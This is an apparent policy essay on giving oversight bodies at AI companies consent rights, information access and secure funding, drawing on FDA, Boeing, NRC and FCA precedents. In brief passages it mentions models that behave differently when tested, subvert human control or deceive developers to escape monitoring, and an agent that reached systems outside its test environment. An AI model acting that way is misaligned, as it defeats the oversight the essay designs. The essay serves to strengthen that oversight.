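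The constitutional rule limits only the federal government. A state could protect its own AI commissioners if its constitution allowed it, although Congress could override the state's AI laws. Private companies have even more freedom. Caputo suggested in 2024 that AI companies give their internal safety teams the same removal protections as independent agencies. Companies can still do this even though the FTC has lost those protections.

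A federal law could build on that freedom by requiring each large AI company to have an oversight body whose members are protected from removal. People outside the government would appoint the members, and the company's charter would set out their powers. But if federal officials appointed the members and had them enforce federal law, the body would start to resemble the audit board, and a court could remove the members' protection on the same grounds.

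## Deciding which actions need the body's consent

Even members who are independent and hard to remove may learn of a decision too late to stop it. The body's rules should therefore list the actions the company cannot take without its approval. Medicine offers the best evidence for requiring approval first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market by not approving it, but it took four years to remove a drug that had failed a crucial trial.

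### Four kinds of right

| Right | What the company must do | If the body does not respond | If the body objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, though it may listen | The company goes ahead | The company may go ahead |
| Consultation | Ask the body before acting | The company goes ahead after asking | The company may go ahead |
| Halt power | Stop if the body orders it to | The company goes ahead | The company must stop |
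| Consent right | Wait for approval | The company waits | The company may not act |

Google's short-lived council could only advise. A right to be consulted is more useful, because managers have to reveal their plans while there is still time to change them.

A halt power and a consent right differ only when the body does not respond, and the difference can be hard to see in a charter's wording. "The committee may delay a launch" creates a halt power, while "the company may not launch until the committee approves in writing" creates a consent right. OpenAI's safety committee clearly has a halt power, but it is unclear how far it also has a consent right.

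### The same votes under two rules

Suppose a part-time committee has four members and needs three votes to decide anything. Managers send it the test report for a model they plan to release in 14 days. The chapter on hacking is missing because the tests are still running.

The chair notices the gap on day 4 and asks for the results. The committee meets on day 9, still without them. Two members want to wait, one is satisfied with the rest of the report, and the fourth is travelling. The missing chapter, which is 150 pages long, arrives on the evening of day 13.

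If the committee has a halt power, it needs three votes to stop the launch. It has only two, so the model goes out on day 14, although just one member thought it was ready and none had read the hacking results. A consent right would instead require the managers to get three votes for the launch. They have only one, so they must wait until the members have read the results, which might take another week.

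Requiring the committee's consent also gives managers a reason to finish their reports early and answer questions quickly before the vote, because a late report delays their own launch. If the committee can only halt a launch, managers gain from sending bad news late, because the committee runs out of time to act.

If the model was harmless, the consent right made customers wait a week for nothing. It also doesn't make members careful, since a tired committee could approve the launch on day 14 without opening the chapter.

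### Refusing a drug and withdrawing one

American drug law once gave the FDA something close to a halt power. Before 1962, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. One of the first applications given to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, was for thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved. She judged the safety data incomplete and kept refusing the application despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in Europe.

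Kelsey showed that a halt power can work when a stubborn person uses it, but Congress decided not to depend on such a person. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective, gave the FDA 180 days to review an application, and ended automatic approval. The current statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, still forbids selling a new drug without an approval in effect.

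After approval, the default reverses, and the drug stays on sale until the FDA can remove it. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long that can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 on early evidence that it was reasonably likely to help, and required the maker to complete a further trial. In that trial, 11% of women given Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% of those given a placebo, according to BioSpace's *Based on Failed Confirmatory Trial, FDA Adcom Recommends Pulling AMAG’s Makena*. The difference was not statistically significant, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

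| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2019 | The maker announces the failed trial |
| 29 October 2019 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal |
| 5 October 2020 | FDA staff propose withdrawal, and the maker later requests a hearing |
| October 2022 | The FDA holds the hearing, and its advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal |
| 6 April 2023 | The withdrawal takes effect |

The whole process took four years and four weeks. According to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market*, FDA staff wrote that if they had had both trials when they first considered Makena, they would have concluded that it had not been shown to work. The same evidence would therefore have kept the drug off the market before approval, but because the FDA had already approved it, Makena stayed on sale for four more years.

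The law caused only part of the delay. FDA staff took 19 months to propose withdrawal, after a close first vote. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists argued that the second trial was the misleading one, because the women in it had a much lower risk of premature birth than its planners expected, according to BioSpace's *FDA Intends to Withdraw Approval of Only Treatment for Reducing Preterm Birth*. By then Makena was also standard care, and doctors had no other approved drug to offer. Customers may come to rely on an AI company's model in the same way, which would make withdrawing it much harder than delaying its launch.

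Makena was the first drug that the FDA formally forced off the market after approving it on promising early data, Fortune (2023) reported. In earlier cases, the makers gave up once the agency made its intentions clear. The threat of withdrawal is often enough, but an oversight body most needs its powers when a company won't give up.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 made withdrawal easier by replacing the hearing with a meeting, a written appeal and public comment. It also let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants early approval. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, makers could still expect to have enough time to propose solutions before losing an approval. The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven months from formal notice to final decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. That is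 an improvement, although Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

An AI oversight body can avoid much of this problem by giving approvals that expire. If it approves a model for six months, the company must then apply again with evidence of how the model has behaved. If that evidence is bad or missing, the approval lapses without the body having to vote to withdraw it.

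### Boards that monitor clinical trials

A drug can hurt people long before anyone sells it, so many clinical trials have a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so often only the board can compare the two groups' results while the trial is running.

A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, usually helps choose the board. The FDA's draft guide *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says members should have no other financial relationship with the sponsor. It recommends a written charter that sets out how members join and leave, how often they meet, how many must attend, what data they will see and who will prepare it. The board and the sponsor should agree on the charter before anyone analyses the data, so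 that neither can adjust the rules to suit the results.

The board also needs a stopping boundary, which is how good or bad the results must be before it considers stopping the trial. The boundary has to allow for repeated checks, because someone who looks at the data often enough will eventually see a fluke. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated trial of a treatment that does nothing. About 40% of the way through, 45 of the 143 people in one group had done well, against 29 of 143 in the other. By the usual test, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. By the end, the groups were much larger but the gap was still 16 people, which was no longer statistically significant.

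Boards therefore usually demand strong proof that a treatment works before they stop a trial for that reason. In a Brazilian trial of a stroke procedure, the threshold for stopping at the first check was a result so good that chance alone would produce it less than 1.25% of the time. The result met that threshold, and the researchers followed the advice of the board and the trial's steering committee to stop enrolling patients.

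The FDA notes that boards usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm. Pfizer and BioNTech's 2020 Covid-19 vaccine trial had a rule of this kind, in case the vaccine made the disease worse. Half the volunteers got the vaccine and half got a placebo. If the vaccine made no difference to severe illness, each severe case would be equally likely to come from either group. The rule was to stop if, on that assumption, the probability of a split at least as bad for the vaccine as the one observed was 5% or less, and to raise an alert if it was below 11%.

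If the first four severe cases had all been in vaccinated people, the probability of this happening by chance would have been (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, which was low enough to trigger an alert. A fifth would have lowered it to about 3.1% and triggered the stopping rule, in a trial with more than 43,000 volunteers. In fact, nine of the first ten severe cases were in the placebo group.

These boards can usually only advise, and the sponsor makes the final decision (Bierer et al., 2016). Even a result that crosses a boundary normally does not bind the board. Ciolino and colleagues think this is right, because members should consider everything else they know about the trial. American regulations require a monitoring board only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent.

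Sponsors still have good reasons to listen, because they must investigate a board's safety warning and report it to the FDA if the drug may have caused the problem, and the FDA can stop the trial or refuse to approve the drug. A company that copied such a charter for its AI safety committee would get the expertise and the clear procedures, but it would have less reason to follow the committee's advice without a regulator that could act on its warnings.

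### How a board challenged AstraZeneca

A board that can only advise has more influence if someone outside the company also receives its advice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, formed the board that monitored AstraZeneca's American Covid-19 vaccine trial. The board gave its recommendations to the company and to two government bodies that helped fund the trial, according to NIH's *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021). One was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH.

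On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective. That night the board wrote to all three organisations. It complained that the company had chosen the number "most favorable for the study", while newer data suggested 69% to 74% (Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*). The institute made the concern public within hours. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a planned cut-off date of 17 February and promised newer results within 48 hours, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. Later that week it published a figure of 76%.

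The board had no power to order a correction, but it got one within days. If it had written only to AstraZeneca, managers could have kept the letter private.

Going public also had drawbacks. The new figure was closer to AstraZeneca's original claim than to the bottom of the board's range. BloombergQuint reported that nobody had raised the concerns with the company's executives before the letter arrived. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, said the vaccine was very likely a very good one and that the dispute might make people more hesitant. Calling the company first might have led to the same correction with less damage.

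An AI oversight body should have the right to send its warnings to a named public authority without management's permission. For disputes that are not urgent, the rules could give the company a day to respond first.

### Where consent should attach at an AI company

Before 1962, drug companies routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them on patients, as Clarke notes. Thalidomide reached some Americans this way, although the FDA never approved it for sale. A consent right that covers only the public release of AI models leaves a similar gap. There are at least five points at which a company could need the oversight body's consent:

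- The start of a large training run. The model does not exist yet, so the body would mainly examine security, containment and the tests planned along the way. The rules need a measurable definition of "large", such as an amount of computing power, and consent can cover one stage of the run at a time.
- Internal use. This means letting staff or automated agents use a new model for ordinary work. The same rule should cover tests that deliberately lower a model's safeguards.
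- External release. The definition should include previews, access for business partners, major upgrades and the removal of safeguards. Otherwise managers could offer a "preview" to millions of people without asking.
- Release of the model's weights. The company cannot recall them afterwards or make anyone install a fix.
- A change to the safety policy. If managers can raise the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, they can remove it from the body's control without breaking any rule.

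The case for consent is strongest for weights, since a mistake is permanent. Makena's withdrawal was slow, but at least it was possible.

A consent right that covers only external release can miss serious harm, as it would have in the Hugging Face incident. Thieves could also steal a model that only staff are using, or the model could damage the company's own code. A few executives could use the model for purposes that no customer or regulator would see.

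Refusing to approve a release is also harder than setting conditions before training starts. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has paid for the training, its staff may depend on the model, and the sales team has a launch date. OpenAI already reviews models before its staff can use them, so requiring the body's consent at that stage would not add a step to the process.

The five points do not all need the same rule. Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan unless the FDA objects, though an ethics board must also approve. Selling the drug requires the FDA's approval. An AI company could similarly need the body's consent for weight releases and for the first internal and first external use of its most capable models. For smaller steps, the company could notify the body, which would have the power to halt them.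 The body should also be able to halt actions it has already consented to, because some dangers will appear only in use.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to consent rights is that they delay good products along with bad ones. A model that could help doctors or find software flaws does no good while a committee reviews it. Members may also be too cautious, since people will blame them if a product they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice who lost out because of a delay. A less careful competitor may also use the time to get ahead. Good rules can reduce these problems but cannot remove them.

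One remedy is a deadline, such as 14 days to decide on a release. The rules must state what happens if the body misses it. If a missed deadline means automatic approval, the consent right turns back into a halt power, like the FDA's before 1962. A better rule would pass the decision to reserve members who have already agreed to be available.

The clock should start only when the company has supplied a complete report, because the company may itself cause the delay. AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill. The trials resumed in much of the world after a week but took seven weeks to restart in the United States. The FDA had asked for more data, and AstraZeneca took over a month to provide it, according to a CNN report cited by Kahn. AstraZeneca said it had struggled to get the data from Oxford University in an acceptable format.

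A narrow scope also lets the body focus on the riskiest changes. If a company makes 100 changes to its models in a year and four create serious new risks, the body can examine those four closely and receive a short notice of the other 96. But managers would have a reason to describe a risky change as routine, so the body must be able to require consent for any change it chooses.

Finally, the rules need an exception for emergencies. A company should never need consent to take a model offline, restore a safeguard or fix a security flaw. Similarly, changes to a clinical trial normally need approval first, but the FDA expects sponsors to act as quickly as possible when patients are in imminent danger.

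An emergency will occasionally justify releasing something, such as a model that can help defend hospitals during a cyberattack. One member on call could approve limited access for 72 hours, after which the approval would lapse unless the full body renewed it. The rules should also state that a competitor's launch is not an emergency, because managers are most likely to cite that reason.

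## Getting information without relying on management

A consent right makes a company wait for its oversight body's approval, but it does not give that body the information it needs to decide. Overseers who know only what managers have told them will usually approve, and they cannot stop something they have never heard of. An oversight body therefore needs sources of information that the company's managers do not control. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily given outside evaluators limited access to work inside the company. California and the European Union require companies to report serious incidents to public authorities, but not to their own overseers.

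### How Boeing's regulator approved the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a consent right over new aircraft, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent wrong data to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

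Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. This is practical because those engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough specialists of its own. Boeing's share of the certification work on the MAX grew from about a third to nearly 90% within three years, according to Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

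The fullest account of what these Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA, knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that the pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about bad sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The House investigators found no evidence that any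 of these employees told the FAA about any of this.

Some of that silence was legal. Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result, and the FAA could hardly ask about a test it did not know about. An oversight body's rules should therefore require the company to report important safety information without being asked, as well as answer questions.

During flight tests in 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, but it did not send the FAA documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, while key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about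 that change to the system. Boeing submitted its formal risk assessment of MCAS only a few months before certification, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, and FAA managers said such timing was not unusual.

Talking to Boeing's senior managers might not have helped. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled with it. Even an honest briefing from him would have left out the most important facts, so the overseer needed to reach the engineers below him. Those engineers were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if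 they reported it.

The FAA shares the blame. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the agency had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

AI companies' own staff also write the test reports that an oversight body reads, but unlike Boeing's delegated employees, they usually have no formal duty to the overseer.

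### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent. Senator Cantwell's office's *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability* summarises the law it passed in December 2020:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The penalty for hiding them is up to $1 million.
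- The FAA cannot delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA approves and can remove the company employees who act for it, and assigns each of them an FAA adviser.
- A company supervisor who harasses or threatens one of these employees faces a civil penalty, and the employees must report any interference.
- Employees and contractors of manufacturers get legal protection when they report safety problems.

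The results have been mixed. The approval rule covers only people companies have selected since January 2022, according to the statute's text on govinfo. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) judged those processes ineffective and found that the agency still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure. A 2025 Senate Commerce Committee letter again cited reports of pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. These staff still depend on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, and an FAA adviser cannot change that.

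A later FAA experiment is more promising. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of similar findings in both sets of weeks, FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could again issue the certificates alone. An AI oversight body could similarly have its own experts repeat some of a company's tests. It should choose those tests at random, because a company that knows when it will be checked can take more care at those times.

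### A right to documents and staff

Delaware law gives a company's directors the right to inspect its books and records for purposes reasonably related to their position, and a director can ask a court to enforce that right. Trustees and outside committee members who are not directors lack this right, so they need an equivalent in the charter or a contract.

An oversight body's right to information should cover records that already exist, such as test logs, incident tickets and messages between engineers. A right to "reports" gives the body only what someone has chosen to write for it. Members and their staff should also be able to interview any employee without a manager in the room.

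An oversight body with access to everything may have more documents than it can read. The House investigation of Boeing collected about 600,000 pages, which would take one person roughly ten years of full-time work to read at two minutes a page. The investigation also had help from whistleblowers and conducted two dozen official interviews, and these sources can help investigators decide which documents to read. An oversight body should therefore be able to search the company's systems itself instead of waiting for documents, and it needs someone who can understand what the search finds.

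### Incident reports within fixed hours

Nuclear regulation has the best-developed reporting deadlines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required a power plant to notify it within one hour of declaring an emergency. Less serious events, such as certain unplanned shutdowns, have deadlines of four or eight hours, and a detailed written report is due within 60 days.

The rules list the reportable events in advance, and the plant must make the first call before it understands the cause. This matters because people often mistake the early signs of an accident for a routine fault, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in. If a rule had required them to report any "serious safety incident", they would have had to decide whether the crashed server counted. They would have needed much less judgement if the rule had covered any AI agent reaching a system outside its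 test environment.

Short lists of observable events also keep the body from receiving hundreds of trivial reports. The company should report any event that it is unsure qualifies, and the body can narrow the list later if most reports prove useless.

### Inspectors on site

The NRC has kept its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and there are about 150 in all, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They can come in at night or on weekends.

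NRC inspectors have unusually broad access to nuclear plants. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they show identification and comply with the plant's security and radiation rules. The plant must provide an office, with a suggested size of 250 square feet, but the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

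Inspectors who work beside a plant's staff every day may start to see problems as the staff do. NRC (1997) said that inspectors' objectivity had been a primary concern since the programme began. Inspectors cannot stay at one plant for more than seven years, must disclose earlier relationships with its staff, and should avoid social events that plant employees attend. The agency loses some knowledge of each plant when inspectors rotate, but with two inspectors, one can stay while the other is replaced.

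It is hard to measure how much the inspectors prevent, because a plant that expects a visit may fix a fault beforehand. *Trump has undermined the agency*, by Nilsen, quotes an NRC employee who said inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. But the NRC has decided that some other inspections add little. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that recent and proposed changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The agency cited years of strong performance and inspections that produced few findings, while critics told Nilsen that the White House was weakening the agency's independence. The NRC still kept both resident inspectors at every plant, which suggests that it values their daily presence more than periodic visits.

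### Experts whom the overseer can order in

An oversight body cannot employ a specialist in every subject. Britain's financial regulators can instead order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside firm investigates a problem and reports on it. The Financial Conduct Authority always sets the scope, and the company under review pays.

The FCA ordered 31 such reviews in the year to March 2026, and 11 outside firms carried them out. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews. The FCA appointed the reviewer itself in five cases and let the company do so in the other 26, although the law requires the FCA to approve the company's choice.

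The FCA completed 19 section 166 reviews in 2025/26 at a total cost of £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each. Three reviews of insurance businesses cost about £625,000 in total, according to FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

The power to commission outside reviews would suit a part-time AI committee well. If members doubted that the company's monitoring could catch a misbehaving agent, they could write the question, choose a specialist and demand an answer before approving a release. The committee should normally appoint the reviewer itself, because a reviewer hired by the company may hope to be hired again. The reviewer should also send the draft to the committee and the company at the same time, so that managers cannot soften it before the committee sees it.

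### Protected channels for employees

Inspectors and outside experts still have to know where to look, and employees can often tell them. In the year to March 2026, whistleblowers' information led the FCA to take direct action 523 times, according to the trade body NPA. In one case, concerns about a firm's leadership and its treatment of customers led to a skilled-person review. These actions don't prove wrongdoing, but the total suggests the FCA has made heavy use of whistleblowers' reports.

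A private oversight body can also link employee reports to inspections. Employees should be able to write to an outside lawyer who works for the body, without using the company's email or telling a supervisor. The body can then use its inspection rights to check a claim without revealing who made it. The company's confidentiality agreements must expressly permit such reports, and the body should be able to review the dismissal of anyone who has made one.

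Some complaints will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge. The right to inspect records helps innocent managers too, because the oversight body can check an accusation before acting on it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, which was too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it would gain work from a move to embedded evaluation, but the incident supports its argument.

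In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) describes their access as employee-level. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

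OpenAI's pilot, which began in November, is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six there for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team is examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is probably enough to answer some of those questions, but it is much shorter than the seven years an NRC inspector may spend at one plant.

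In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI was letting them in voluntarily. A company that does so may decline to keep them on after a bad report, so the oversight body should have the right to appoint evaluators and extend their stay.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. It would start by assessing how AI agents inside the company are monitored, what permissions they have, and how well the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings do not affect decisions. Giving the reports directly to a body with a consent right would largely address that concern.

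Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that let it examine major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. These agencies may have knowledge that private evaluators lack, such as classified information about weapons. Companies take part voluntarily. An oversight body should get the company's advance permission to receive the agencies' findings directly.

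### What the law requires AI companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both set reporting deadlines, but these are much longer than the nuclear ones.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Declared emergency | 1 hour |
| NRC | Listed lesser events | 4 or 8 hours |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
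| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days |

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore fall outside the law. The EU code covers serious cyberattacks more clearly, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the AI Act.

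SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't require them to send these summaries or their incident reports to their oversight bodies. An oversight body's own rules should require the company to give it a copy of everything sent to a regulator, at the same time, and to report less serious events on a shorter deadline.

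Whistleblower protection is similarly incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list conversations with outside experts, like those of the three researchers OpenAI fired, among the reports it protects.

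The law also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. At Anthropic, the reports would go to the directors but not necessarily to the trustees who chose them.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it may do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States and stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

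### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Their training methods are very valuable to competitors, and the same outside group may work with competing companies, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Every additional person with access is another target for spies. A detailed public report on how a company's monitoring fails could help attackers exploit the failure.

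Embedding evaluators in the company reduces some of these risks, as GovAI argues, because they can work under stronger security controls than if the company sent them its material. They can read records and query a model on the company's machines without taking away a copy of either. Nuclear inspectors similarly follow the plant's security rules but can go wherever its employees go.

Public reports are a harder problem because Anthropic can require redactions, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a real secret or hides an embarrassing result. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo can at least disclose that it did not see something. A stronger arrangement would let the company redact the public version but never the version the oversight body receives. If evaluators found that a monitor misses 30% of dangerous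 actions because of a particular flaw, the public version could give the percentage and leave out the flaw until the company has fixed it. The evaluators should log every redaction with the company's reason, and the body should settle disputes.

Some material may be too sensitive to show every member of the body. One member and one technical adviser could inspect it in a secure room and tell the others what it means for their decision. If the company objects to that too, it should have to propose another way for the body to check the same fact. Until the body has checked the fact, the company's application for consent should count as incomplete.

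## Securing money and staff

An oversight body with the right to search a company's systems still needs staff to do it, and whoever controls its budget can take those staff away without changing its legal powers. For most bodies, the safest income is a levy that the company must pay at a rate it cannot change, though levies have failed when a large payer could move to another regulator. The strongest evidence on who should pay comes from India, where auditors reported pollution far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

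| Source of money | Who can cut it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant from the company | The company, every year | A newspaper group stopped paying Britain's press complaints body |
| Endowment the company cannot take back | Nobody can withdraw it, but the company can decline to add to it | Meta has reduced its payments to its Oversight Board |
| Levy | Whoever sets the rate, and any payer that can leave | A US bank regulator was lenient with its largest payer, which then failed |
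| Public appropriation | The legislature, and officials who refuse to request or spend the money | Fannie Mae lobbied Congress to cut its regulator's budget |

An annual grant is the easiest of these to arrange and to stop. British newspapers voluntarily funded the Press Complaints Commission, which handled complaints about their articles. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which published the *Daily Express*, stopped paying, and the commission stopped taking complaints about its papers. Even a grant that nobody cancels can make an oversight body's members cautious, because they know their decisions may affect next year's budget.

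### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories neither choose nor pay their auditors.

The old system had strict formal rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

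The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
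- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, which looked more plausible than a very low one. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

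Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system than in the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

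The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win more work. Random assignment would also not help if the fee were too low to pay for the tests.

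The central pool was filled with money raised for the study, not collected from the plants, so the experiment did not fully test a levy. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's tendency to deceive. Two honest evaluators might get different results from the same model, so an AI oversight body should be careful about paying evaluators for accuracy. It could still choose each model's evaluator, pay a fixed fee, and have a second evaluator repeat one test in five on the same version of the model.

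### Making the company pay what its overseer needs

American law lets one kind of overseer inside a company decide how much funding it needs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, in charge of hiring, paying and supervising the outside auditor. The company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", for the auditor and for any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires. The SEC extended the rule to the committee's own administrative costs. Stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks the rule.

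Managers can complain about the bill but have no right to set it. OpenAI's agreement to support its Foundation contains a similar term. Copying the rule takes only one sentence in a charter, and the overseer does not need to predict its costs years ahead. Nobody can measure how much the funding rule alone improved audits, because Congress changed much else about auditing at the same time.

The threat of losing a stock market listing makes the audit rule hard to ignore. If a company withheld funds from a private oversight body, the body would have to sue, possibly without the money to do so. Its charter should therefore require the company to pay each quarter's budget in advance, into an account that only the body controls. If managers think the body is wasting money, they can take the dispute to an arbitrator, but only after paying.

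### Meta's Oversight Board

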